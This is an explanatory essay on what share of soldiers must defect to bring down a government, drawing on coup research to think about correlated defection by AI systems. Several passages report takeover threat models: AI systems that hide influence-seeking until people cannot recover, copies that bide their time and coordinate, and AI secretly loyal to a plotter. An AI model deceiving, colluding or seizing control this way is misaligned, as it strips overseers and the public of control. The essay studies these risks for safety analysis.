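# What Share of a Regime's Security Forces Must Defect to Topple It, and What This Implies for AI Systems

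## What does the comparison between defecting soldiers and defecting AI systems claim?

Every government rules through people who could refuse to serve it. Soldiers and police use force on its orders, while civil servants, technicians and workers in state industries collect its taxes and keep its trains and power stations running. If enough of them stop obeying, or join the government's opponents, it falls. Political scientists have long studied how this happens in coups and revolutions. Since about 2019, several writers on AI risk have similarly argued that if AI systems come to do most of a society's military and economic work, and many of them turn against the people who deployed them at the same time, those people may be unable to regain control. If history showed what share of the people serving a regime had to defect to topple it, that share might hint at how much work people could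 hand to AI systems before a joint defection became decisive.

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume found nothing more surprising than "the easiness with which the many are governed by the few". He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them, in tyrannies as much as in free states. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

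Hume's remark explains why a ruler needs the guards, but not why a small part of the armed forces has sometimes been enough to end a government while the rest stayed in their barracks, armed and undefeated. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions", units of some hundreds of soldiers each, where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

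### Coups, mutinies and revolutions

Security forces are the army, police, paramilitaries, guards and intelligence services that a government can order to use force. Administrative personnel are the civil servants, technicians and state-sector workers whose routine work keeps a government running.

Many scholars use the definition of a coup from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which was based on a comparison of fourteen earlier studies. It defines a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. The definition excludes a revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over poor food rations, which was a mutiny because the police never challenged the prime minister. It also excludes General Anupong's blunt advice to Thailand's prime minister to step down in 2008, which was legal, and the Tanzanian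 army's removal of Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979, because the army was a foreign force. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

Unlike a coup, a revolution is carried out by large numbers of people with no position in the state. Soldiers matter in revolutions too, but usually because of how they respond to a crowd. The distinction is not always clear in practice, and one event can include both a coup and a revolution.

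Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By this rule, 227 of the 457 attempts they found between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, or about half. The Soviet plotters of 1991 count as failures because they removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they chose it because outsiders can check it, while plotters' real aims are nearly impossible to establish.

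### Changing sides, standing aside, shirking

Soldiers who no longer want to serve a government can respond in several ways, which accounts of a regime's fall often conflate. They can change sides, bringing their weapons and perhaps their whole unit, and strictly speaking only this is defection. They can stand aside, refusing or failing to act for the government without joining its opponents, by staying in barracks or going home. Or they can shirk, keeping their posts and appearing to obey while working slowly or badly.

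The government loses a hundred soldiers whether they change sides or stand aside, but its enemies gain a hundred only if they change sides. Shirkers are the hardest to count, since the government may not learn about them until it gives an important order.

In AXRP's episode 46 (2025), the interviewer suggested that a plotter would need nearly all AI systems to be loyal. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report, disagreed. He said that if 10% were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% fell back on inaction in any constitutional crisis, that "would be enough". His example depends on the 90% standing aside, so reporting it as a 10% threshold leaves out most of the explanation.

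*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, already distinguishes between these kinds of disobedience. It allows Claude to refuse a task openly, like a conscientious objector, but tells it not to shirk by secretly withholding effort, or to defect jointly by colluding with other AI systems, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour.

### The argument about AI systems

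Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems take over a growing part of military and economic work, because they are useful and because a state or firm that holds back falls behind its rivals.
2. Many of these systems share their training, or are copies of a single model, so a fault in one is likely to be present in many. They might therefore act against the people who deployed them at about the same time and for the same cause. This is correlated defection.
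3. Systems that would defect have good reason to behave well until they can succeed. Years of good service are then weak evidence about what they will do later.
4. Past some level of delegation, people could not reverse a joint defection, because reversing it would take work that only the systems still do.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described training as a search through many possible ways of behaving that keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would score well too, because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. Tests for good conduct might only reward systems for seeming well-behaved. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. If it did, they would spend the early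 years making themselves useful. A society that dealt well with small, isolated failures might never get a medium-sized warning. The systems' incentives would change when society reached a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". He expected the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more.

Christiano's phrase covers more than defection. In the cascade he describes, some systems break down because events have taken them far from their training conditions, and frightened people make things worse. A city loses power whether the systems controlling its grid malfunction or rebel, but the history of soldiers who changed sides is relevant only to rebellion.

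He also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but that fails in the same way. This resembles troops standing aside more than troops changing sides. One reader objected in the comments that such wording misleads people into picturing a takeover without robot armies. The reader argued that any serious army would be robotic by that stage, and that humans could not overcome it. The reader seems right that the machines would hold the military power, but that doesn't settle whether they would need to use it.

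Two years later, in an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano described the fourth step in terms of labour. He argued that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they cannot reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be against it. That situation is far beyond any threshold, so it doesn't help in finding where the threshold is.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems would win if they rebelled, leaving aside why they would rebel. He assumed systems no cleverer than people. Using a published estimate of computing costs, he reckoned that the hardware needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the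 US armed forces, reserves included, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, while businesses would place them throughout the economy, perhaps in control of drones and military aircraft. Karnofsky compared them to a population in revolt, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a chance to band together. He thought hostile AI systems would wait in the same way.

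In his essay, he assumes that the AI systems would coordinate and offers no evidence for this. He also wrote that victory depends on how the number and resources of AI systems compare with those of humans. But coup plotters can succeed with a few battalions, without outnumbering their opponents. If a joint defection of AI systems worked more like a coup than a civil war, delegation to them could become dangerous well before they outnumbered humans.

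By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, and he discussed coordination again in 80,000 Hours' episode *#226*. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of getting different companies' AI systems to act together. He thought humanity would be in serious trouble if almost all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons. He added that a hostile system's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong until people had put it in charge of everything.

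The argument depends heavily on how far AI systems would fail together, which is an empirical question. Anthropic warns that, because Claude operates at scale, its errors can repeat across many conversations and become harder to correct. Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same issue about safeguards, arguing that developers who stack several protections gain safety only to the extent that the layers do not fail together. Neither point establishes that systems with common training would *rebel* together, because a repeated error is much weaker than a shared plan.

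The recent literature also considers a human who uses AI systems to seize power. Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and that the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that do the same work could make those people unnecessary, and if the systems never refused, a usurper would not have to persuade anybody. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" a usurper needs, and to refuse. This is in tension with the fear of correlated defection, because AI systems that can refuse together hold the power that Hume saw in the emperor's guards.

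### A share of what?

A hypothetical country has an army of 100,000, with 5,000 soldiers stationed near the capital and the rest several days' march away. One night, 2,500 of the soldiers near the capital rebel and take the ministries and the broadcasting station within hours. A historian could accurately describe the rebels as 2.5% of the army or as half of the soldiers close enough to affect the outcome.

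The relevant force is the smaller group, made up of the units that can reach and affect the decisive place before the outcome is settled. Edward Luttwak's handbook on the coup, from the late 1960s, starts from a count of this kind. The size of the relevant force depends on roads, aircraft and time as much as on loyalty, as a few variations on the invented country show.

| Group counted | Its size | Share made up by 2,500 rebels |
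|---|---|---|
| Soldiers near the capital | 5,000 | 50% |
| The same, if 15,000 reinforcements can arrive in time | 20,000 | 12.5% |
| The whole army | 100,000 | 2.5% |
| The army plus 150,000 police and paramilitaries | 250,000 | 1% |

If the same 2,500 rebels were stationed at a distant border, they would still be 2.5% of the army but would not be part of the relevant force.

The figure also depends on how many defectors rebel and how many only stand aside. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 5,000 rebel while 3,500 stay in barracks. The government then has 500 defenders, outnumbered two to one by rebels who make up 1% of the army. In general, if the relevant force has N members, of whom R rebel and S stand aside, the rebels outnumber the loyal troops when R is greater than (N − S)/2. That means more than half of the relevant force must rebel if nobody stands aside, but just over 5% is enough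 if 90% do. Rebels who outnumber the loyal troops may still lose, since the formula leaves out weapons, position and nerve.

A threshold is the share of a group whose defection or standing aside is enough to bring the government down, so the group must be specified for the threshold to mean anything. This is harder for AI systems because it is not obvious what to count: running copies, distinct models, the companies that supply them, the weapons they operate or the hours of work they do. A model that accounted for 2% of all running copies might still operate every air-defence battery around a capital.

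Within these limits, historical cases can still suggest mechanisms, such as how a small force can win while a large one waits. They can also rule out some guesses. A single government that fell to a fortieth of its army would refute the belief that a majority must always defect. But they can't establish one share that applies everywhere, because in the invented country the share changes with the location of the barracks even if every soldier's opinions stay the same. Success also means different things for soldiers and AI systems. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, whereas Christiano was writing about an unrecoverable loss of control.

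## What share of an army has a successful coup needed?

In 1967 the Portuguese armed forces had about 150,000 members. The military strategist Edward Luttwak (2016), in *Coup d'État*, a revised edition of his 1968 handbook, estimated that perhaps 4,000 of them, or 2.7%, could have affected a coup in Lisbon.

Most of the others were too far away. About 100,000 soldiers, the best trained and equipped, were serving in Angola, Mozambique and Portuguese Guinea, along with the air force's 3,000 paratroopers. The two divisions at home were well below strength. One, in central Portugal, had motor transport for only about 2,000 men, apart from a few with armoured vehicles. The other, in the north, had perhaps 3,000 soldiers with some training, and vehicles for about half of them. That left three or four battalions, not counting raw conscripts and men who had no way to reach Lisbon.

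Luttwak counts only forces that could intervene in the 12 to 24 hours before the plotters control the machinery of government, because troops who arrive later will find either a new government giving them orders or a coup that has already failed. A longer window would have enlarged the relevant force in Portugal, whose air force could bring home about 1,000 men a day. If the outcome had stayed open for a week, 7,000 soldiers from Africa could have joined the original 4,000, and the relevant force would have grown to about 7% of the armed forces.

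Plotters would have needed only some of the 4,000, so the 2.7% is not a threshold. To outnumber the loyal troops, they would have needed just over 2,000 rebels (1.3% of the armed forces) if nobody stood aside, and just over 200 if 90% of the 4,000 did. Luttwak was also describing a hypothetical coup. His count was seven years old when middle-ranking officers overthrew the Portuguese regime in April 1974.

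Rulers have made the same calculation. In June 1967, as Israeli forces turned on Syria, the war minister, Hafez al-Assad, begged the head of the junta, Salah Jadid, to send the army's two best brigades to the front. By Luttwak's account, Jadid kept them in barracks at Homs and Damascus because they might save a few square miles at the front, but without them he could lose the regime. He had used the same two brigades to take power the year before. In 1965, the plotters in Indonesia were hurt by where their troops were. Communists had infiltrated some powerful army units, but many of these were in the jungles of Borneo while anti-Communist paratroopers and marines took over Jakarta.

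### How a few absences can ground a brigade

Luttwak imagines a country with three forces that could intervene in a coup. A battalion of 1,000 men is in the capital, 1,500 men with tanks are 30 kilometres away, and a brigade of 3,000 is 300 kilometres away and would have to come by air. He estimates that if either of the nearer forces lost the cooperation of 10% of its men, it would lose about 10% of its effectiveness, since the rest could still fight in the capital. The distant brigade depends on a few specialists, such as pilots, so losing the cooperation of those specialists, perhaps 1% of its men, could keep the whole brigade out of the capital.

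In this example, 1% of the brigade is 30 specialists. If they stand aside, the brigade's 3,000 soldiers drop out of the contest, 100 for each specialist, and the relevant force shrinks from 5,500 to 2,500. The number of rebels needed to outnumber the loyal troops then falls from just over 2,750 to just over 1,250, although nobody has changed sides.

Luttwak offers the 1% as an illustration and did not measure it in any army. He also limits the claim to particular tasks, such as reaching the capital. A brigade without pilots can still defend its own base. But the reasoning is sound wherever many people depend on a few who are hard to replace, and those few need not be soldiers. In 1917, when General Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd, then the Russian capital, the railway workers' union refused to transport them. Luttwak calls the union's part in Kornilov's defeat decisive. The railway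 workers were civilians, so a count of disloyal soldiers would not include them.

### Coups with a headcount

Counts of rebels are rare and rough. Several come from Ruth First, a South African journalist who interviewed participants and witnesses in Africa between 1964 and 1968. In *The Barrel of a Gun*, First (1970) was struck by how few soldiers some of the continent's coups had needed. The table combines her figures with others from Japan, Madagascar and Niger. A dash means the share is too uncertain to state.

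| Event | Rebels | Compared with | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | More than 1,000 | The whole army | – | Failed |
| Congo, 1960 | 200 | Other forces in the capital | Largest under one person | Took power temporarily |
| Ghana, February 1966 | 500 | An army of 10,000 | 5% (3.4% on a larger count of the army) | Succeeded |
| Dahomey, December 1967 | 60 | An army of about 800 in 1963 | 7.5%, very rough | Succeeded |
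| Madagascar, October 2025 | One army unit, size uncertain | The armed forces | – | Succeeded |
| Niger, August 2026 | "Hundreds", according to state media | The armed forces | – | Failed |

The Ghanaian coup overthrew Kwame Nkrumah, whose party First describes as supposedly one of the most formidable political machines in Africa. She counts 500 rebels in an army of 10,000, or 5%. Another count puts the army at about 14,600, which reduces the rebels' share to 3.4%. Ghana also had some 14,000 police, and including them would bring the share below 2%. But the police commissioner helped form the new government, so it would be odd to count his whole force as potential defenders of the old one.

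The figure for Dahomey, now Benin, is even less certain. Sixty paratroopers overthrew General Soglo in December 1967, according to First. Time magazine put the army's strength at 800 in 1963, when Soglo first took power. If the army had doubled by 1967, the paratroopers were less than 4% of it.

In the Congo, Colonel Mobutu took the capital with 200 men. According to First, no other single person there controlled a larger force at the time. That comparison is more informative than a percentage of the Congolese army, because it sets Mobutu's men against those who could have stopped them that day. In Sierra Leone, the difference between the whole army and the troops nearby hardly mattered, because the army was a single battalion and one barracks in the capital was the centre of power. When privates and non-commissioned officers overthrew the military government in April 1968, nearly all of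 the army was close enough to take part.

The attempted coup in Tokyo failed even though it had twice as many rebels as the coup in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers, killed several political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. Some senior officers sympathised with them, undecided ones considered joining, and the rebels seemed likely to win. Their numbers had not changed when the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against them himself. Within three days the army had turned on them and their soldiers were deserting.

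### Madagascar in 2025 and Niger in 2026

Two recent cases show how much a coup's success depends on what other units do. In Madagascar, young people had been protesting since 25 September 2025, and an army unit called CAPSAT joined them on 11 October. Three days later, according to International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025), CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the unit had taken power and suspended the constitution. The National Assembly had just impeached President Andry Rajoelina, who had reportedly already left the country.

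According to DW's *Madagascar* (2025), CAPSAT handles the army's personnel, administration, logistics and technical services. It is not a front-line combat unit. Its officers declared that all orders to the armed forces would now come from their headquarters, and they urged other troops to refuse orders to fire on protesters. They also chose a new army chief, General Demosthene Pikulas. The armed forces minister attended the ceremony and gave Pikulas his blessing.

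Like Luttwak's airlifted brigade, CAPSAT had little firepower but controlled functions on which the rest of the army relied. It is less clear that those functions decided the outcome. CAPSAT was also known for having brought Rajoelina himself to power by supporting a revolt in 2009. A risk analyst told DW that the unit's history, legitimacy and links to business and political elites turned the outcome against him, even though he had placed loyalists in other units. There were also large crowds in the capital. A headcount of CAPSAT would be useful, but it would not show how much each of these factors mattered.

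In Niger, a mutiny by elite combat troops failed. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers seized Base 101, the air base beside the airport in the capital, Niamey. State media, cited in The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), reported "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". Most came from the special forces that fight jihadist groups near the borders with Mali and Burkina Faso, according to RFI's *Niger* (2026). They held the base until the next evening, but the presidential guard drove them back from the presidency and the national television station. They had hoped other army units would join them, but none did.

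The guard had help from Africa Corps, a Russian state paramilitary force. Wassim Nasr, an analyst quoted in the Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), said that the mutineers outnumbered the guardsmen sent to retake the base, and that it was unclear who was in control until Africa Corps intervened on the ground and from the air. Africa Corps is thought to have only 200 to 300 personnel in Niger, and its headquarters was at the same airport. A count of Niger's armed forces would leave these personnel out, but they were as much a part of the relevant force as any local battalion.

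Accounts differ on how much the Russians contributed. Security sources told Reuters (*Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny*, 2026) that government forces had retaken the base after hours of fighting. Russia's ambassador gave much of the credit to Africa Corps, though he had an obvious interest in doing so. Moussa Traoure's analysis for allAfrica, *Mali* (2026), reports that Algeria's air force also helped.

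Traoure also suggests why the guard stayed loyal. He writes that Niger effectively has two armies. The country's military ruler, Abdourahamane Tiani, commanded the presidential guard for twelve years before he took power in 2023. The guard has since received the best equipment and the most comfortable postings, while regular units have been losing men at the front. The soldiers with the strongest grievances therefore had to travel to the capital, where the guard, which had the most to lose, was already stationed.

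The government survived because a small force was willing to fight for it and a smaller foreign force came to help. Luttwak had warned that a single loyal formation could defeat a coup if the plotters' forces were few and everyone else stayed neutral. When most of the army stays neutral, a few hundred soldiers can be enough to carry out a coup or to stop one.

### How often coup attempts succeed

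Since headcounts are scarce, most research on coups starts from whether attempts succeeded. Powell and Thyne's finding that about half of attempts succeed has held up as they extended their list. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count 235 successes among the 475 attempts in the version of that list that runs to 2017. They compare that version with five other datasets, including their own, whose success rates range from 40% (210 of 530 attempts) to 51% (207 of 409).

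The differences partly reflect judgments about what to include. Albrecht and colleagues require plotters to hold power for ten days, instead of Powell and Thyne's seven. They dropped 34 events from Powell and Thyne's list and added 37 others. Some of the dropped events were mutinies, and in others they could not identify the plotters. They count 229 successes in 477 attempts, or 48%, so these choices made little difference to the overall rate.

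A success rate of one half doesn't show what share of an army plotters need, because it averages attempts by generals who already command most of the troops in a capital with attempts by corporals who command none.

Coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders have a higher rank, according to Orbach's summary of work by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He grouped them by whether their leaders were generals, officers from major to colonel, or captains and below. Singh thinks senior officers succeed more often because they are better able to convince others that the coup has already won.

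Albrecht and colleagues also found that coups from the top succeed much more often, but they define the top by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite, whatever their rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. They class the first as a coup from below and the second as a coup from above, because by 1954 Nasser sat on the ruling junta. On their definition, 286 of 477 attempts (60%) came from below, while Singh put 197 of his 471 (42%) in the middle and bottom groups. The conclusion is more believable because it holds under both definitions, even though they so often classify individual coups differently.

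Rank also makes rebels harder to count. When a general orders a battalion to surround the presidential palace, some of the soldiers may support the coup, others may just be obeying orders, and a few may not know there is a coup. Luttwak attributes General Sisi's seizure of power in Egypt in 2013 to the obedience of an army with a rigid command system. One could count a single defector in that case, or several hundred thousand. Neither figure is very comparable to the sixty paratroopers in Dahomey, who had no such command behind them.

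Coups were also significantly more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, according to *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025), which collected data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Plotters were less likely to capture the leader where the regime had created a presidential guard. This makes the few hundred people around a president more valuable to the government than their share of the army suggests. Rulers also divide their forces for other reasons, and research on this practice, called counterbalancing, covers many more kinds of unit than palace guards.

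Two failed coups illustrate the pattern. In Morocco in August 1972, air force fighter jets fired on King Hassan II's airliner and strafed it after it landed. The king survived, loyal troops came to protect him, and others arrested hundreds of people at the rebels' air base. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters took over a major television station but did not kill or capture President Erdoğan, who addressed the nation through an aide's phone. Angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup.

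Matthews's result is still a correlation. Well-organised plots with many allies in the palace are more likely to capture the president, but they are also more likely to succeed for other reasons. A coup can also succeed without capturing the president, as in Madagascar, where soldiers took power even though Rajoelina escaped.

### Why the small successes stand out

A coup by a few dozen soldiers soon becomes widely known if it succeeds, but a failed attempt may get only a paragraph in a newspaper, and the government may prefer not to admit how close it came to succeeding. Soldiers who succeed also write about what they did. According to First, Ghana's officers had been "prolific in print", and she used their accounts alongside her interviews. The three headcounts she gives to show how easily soldiers could take power, in the Congo, Dahomey and Ghana, are all from successful coups. Her list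 of African coups includes some failures, but she mentions the abortive attempts in Niger, Senegal and the Ivory Coast only in a closing sentence.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the success rate. Suppose small factions attempt 100 coups and 20 succeed. Historians work out the size of the rebel force in 18 of the successes but only 8 of the 80 failures. Someone who studies the 26 coups with a known headcount will find that small factions won 69% of the time, when they actually won 20% of the time.

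Two similar coup attempts in Ghana had opposite results. The first succeeded in 1966, and Colonel Afrifa, one of its leaders, published an account so detailed that critics complained it could serve as instructions. In April 1967 Lieutenant Arthur tried to overthrow the new government in much the same way and failed. A reader who knew only about the 1966 coup might wrongly conclude that a few hundred Ghanaian soldiers with the right plan could take the country at any time.

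Large datasets reduce this problem because they include failures as well as successes, but they do not remove it. Singh's definition of an attempt, which Anderson (2016) quotes in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, requires an explicit action by part of the security forces and excludes conspiracies. Plotters who count their supporters and give up therefore never enter the data. Orbach describes middle-ranking Japanese officers in the early 1930s who planned two coups and abandoned both when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. If many weak plots end this way, the recorded attempts will be stronger than the average plot, and a success rate of one half will overstate the chances of a typical conspiracy.

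Failed coups can also go uncounted because they are labeled as something else. Most reports called the events in Niamey a mutiny, and the soldiers' main grievance seems to have been the army's losses against the jihadists. Yet they tried to take the presidency and the television station, which suggests that they wanted more than ammunition and reinforcements. A researcher who accepts the label will leave Niger off the list of failed coups, even though the same events would have been called a coup if the soldiers had reached Tiani and announced a new government.

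### The soldiers who did nothing

Even an accurate count of the rebels leaves out what the rest of the army did. By First's figures for Ghana, 9,500 soldiers were not among the rebels. Some of them may have fought for Nkrumah, since First names Ghana as an exception to the rule that African coups caused few casualties. Others may have been too far away to help, or have waited to see who would win. We can't tell from the statement that 5% of the army overthrew the government how many soldiers were in each group.

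Luttwak gives two reasons why units stay neutral during a coup. Some are waiting to see what happens, and others need time to gather and move. Speed helps the plotters with both groups, and they can lose both if they delay. If the coup ends quickly, the units that need time never become part of the relevant force, but those that wait by choice are part of it throughout and could still change the result.

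In Ghana, the 500 rebels would have outnumbered the government's defenders only if fewer than 500 other soldiers fought back. By First's count of the army, that required more than 9,000 soldiers, about 95% of those who did not rebel, to be out of reach or unwilling to fight. If 1,000 of them had defended Nkrumah, they would have outnumbered the rebels two to one, even though the rebels would still have been 5% of the army.

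## Why do the remaining soldiers follow a small faction?

In 1966, 500 Ghanaian soldiers overthrew their government while the other 9,500 failed to stop them. Naunihal Singh, who wrote *Seizing Power*, interviewed Ghanaian officers who had been on the rebel or government side in later coups. According to Orbach, most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They backed whichever side seemed likely to win, out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers.

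### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh argues that both sides in a coup hope to govern the same country afterwards and don't want to ruin it with a civil war. They hold back, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. This would explain why most coups kill few people. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports that the officers in Singh's study were reluctant to fire on fellow soldiers or to sacrifice their own men to a lost cause. Singh's argument is an objection to Luttwak's handbook, which treats a coup much like a battle that the stronger or more skilful side should win.

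Other writers compare a coup to an election, which the side with more supporters in the army and the political elite should win. A historian told Orbach that the July 1944 plot against Hitler was Nazi Germany's last ballot, in which only the generals could vote. Singh's interviews count against this view, since most of the officers did not choose sides according to their beliefs. He also cites Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt against Venezuela's President Pérez, which had widespread support. Singh thinks it failed because the plotters garbled their message.

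Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice is to do what enough others will do. An officer may dislike the plotters and still join them because he expects the other officers to join, and fighting those officers would be the worst outcome for him. If Singh is right, the winner is the side that most officers expect the others to back, even if that side is weaker or less popular.

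### Two colonels

Singh uses a standard example from game theory, the "battle of the sexes", in which two people prefer different options but would both rather choose the same one than choose differently. In an invented version, two colonels, A and B, each command a regiment in the capital. A wants a coup to succeed and B wants the government to survive, but neither wants to fight the other. Each number is how much a colonel values an outcome.

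| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| **A backs the government** | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

If both back the coup, B is disappointed, but he would fall from 2 to 0 by switching sides alone. If both back the government, A is disappointed but has the same reason not to switch. So the game has two stable outcomes, and the same officers, with the same weapons and opinions, can either keep the government in power or bring it down.

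Each colonel's choice depends on what he expects the other to do. Let p be the probability he assigns to the other backing the coup. A does better by backing it if 3p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 0.4. For B, the condition is 2p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 0.6. B will therefore help overthrow a government he supports if he thinks A is more than 60% likely to back the coup.

Plotters can win B over by changing what he expects A to do, without changing his politics or threatening him. Singh advises them to take over a broadcasting station and announce that the coup has already succeeded. In a New York Times remark quoted by the Kellogg Institute, he warned plotters not to say that they could win with the army's support: "What you say is 'We've already won.'" Singh calls this "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of his book.

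### Why a broadcast works better than a message

Each officer also learns from the broadcast what the others have heard. Singh draws on the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, as Good Authority points out. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose the plotters send both colonels the same text message, and both read it. Each thinks it only 30% likely that the other has read it, and assumes that a colonel who hasn't will stay loyal. A will defect only if the chance that B defects is above 40%, and B needs the chance that A defects to be above 60%, so both stay loyal. If they had heard the message on the radio in the same officers' mess, each would have known that the other had heard it, though they might still not have believed it.

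In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó used Twitter to call on the army to rise against President Nicolás Maduro. In an interview with Foreign Policy that same day, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explained that an officer who saw the tweet could not know how many other officers had seen it. He could guess that few had, because military intelligence would see any soldier who followed Guaidó's account as a traitor. Guaidó also appeared with low-ranking soldiers behind him, but a general at his side would have been far more persuasive.

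In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, Singh estimated that a viral tweet reaches about 2% of the population over five days, while everyone in the military hears a broadcast at the same time. He thought Maduro made a mistake by waiting 12 hours to respond, which made him look weak, but Maduro survived. A government has an advantage in this kind of game because everyone was obeying it the day before.

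Soldiers need a broadcast because they can't otherwise tell what other soldiers intend to do. That uncertainty may be less of a problem for copies of a single AI model.

### How good is Singh's evidence?

Singh's statistical evidence consists of two correlations. Coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and so do coups in countries where earlier ones succeeded. Albrecht and colleagues sorted coup leaders by political standing instead of rank and found that 76.4% of attempts by elite officers succeeded, compared with 29% of attempts by other officers.

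Singh attributes senior officers' greater success in coups to their powers of persuasion, but Sutton points out that rank may simply bring more hard power. A general can order more troops into the street than a captain can, so a theory of coups as battles also predicts that generals will win more often. This makes the correlation between rank and success poor evidence for choosing between the two theories.

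The correlation with past outcomes fits coordination better, because an old failure does not reduce the number of tanks available today. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, everyone knows it is fairly strong. Officers may then not rebel however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, is less convinced, arguing that officers could blame old failures on incompetent plotters and still follow a new leader they respected.

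Singh's case studies are more direct evidence, but they can be hard to interpret. He argues that Lieutenant Arthur's coup attempt in Ghana in April 1967 nearly succeeded because the plotters' control of the messages created a "fog of coup" and discouraged senior officers from resisting. Yet the attempt collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz finds it odd to count this in favour of the theory, since the officers' loyalty seems to have mattered more than the messaging. A more generous reading is that the messages worked on officers who wanted to be on the winning side, but not on the few who had already made up their minds.

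Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and Orbach doubts that they represent coups everywhere. His own example is the German plot of July 1944. While nobody was sure whether Hitler was alive, the plotters influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. But the plotters had failed to take the radio stations, and once Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced that Hitler had survived, even their supporters began to abandon them.

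That sequence fits the coordination theory well, but Orbach adds that both sides had assumed from the start that German soldiers would not follow anyone against Hitler while he was alive. Even an officer who privately despised Hitler had to take other people's devotion to him into account. Ideology can therefore affect a coup even if every officer cares only about being on the winning side, because it shapes what each expects the others to do.

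### One person in a hundred

An army has many more than two officers, and most can watch what others do before they commit themselves. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assumed that each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and he called that number the person's threshold. "Personal threshold" is a clearer name here because it distinguishes this number from the share of an army needed to topple a government.

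In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Granovetter then changed one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still riots, but nobody follows, because everyone else now needs at least two others to riot first. The number of rioters falls from 100 to 1, although the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the first crowd was much angrier than the second.

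The second crowd now has two people with a threshold of 2. If they could talk to each other, each could promise to go if the other did. Each would then have two companions, the other and the person who had already started. That would bring in the person with a threshold of 3, and the whole crowd would follow. In an army, a few conspiring officers can close the same kind of gap in thresholds by agreeing in advance to move together, even if none of them would have moved alone.

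In practice nobody can see other people's thresholds, and people in a dictatorship have good reason to hide theirs. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that this helps explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who dislike a government often pretend to support it because honesty is dangerous. Kuran calls this preference falsification. Each person's pretence makes the government look stronger to everyone else, so discontent can grow for years with little outward sign. Once a few people speak out, others find it safer to stop pretending.

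Soldiers probably have more reason than most people to hide their views, since their superiors can read disloyalty into small things, as they did with the Venezuelan officers and Guaidó's Twitter account. A survey of soldiers would therefore be a poor guide to how many would join a coup. Kuran also argued that after a regime falls, people who were happy under it have reason to claim they had always opposed it, which makes its fall look more inevitable than it was.

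### From private estimates to a threshold

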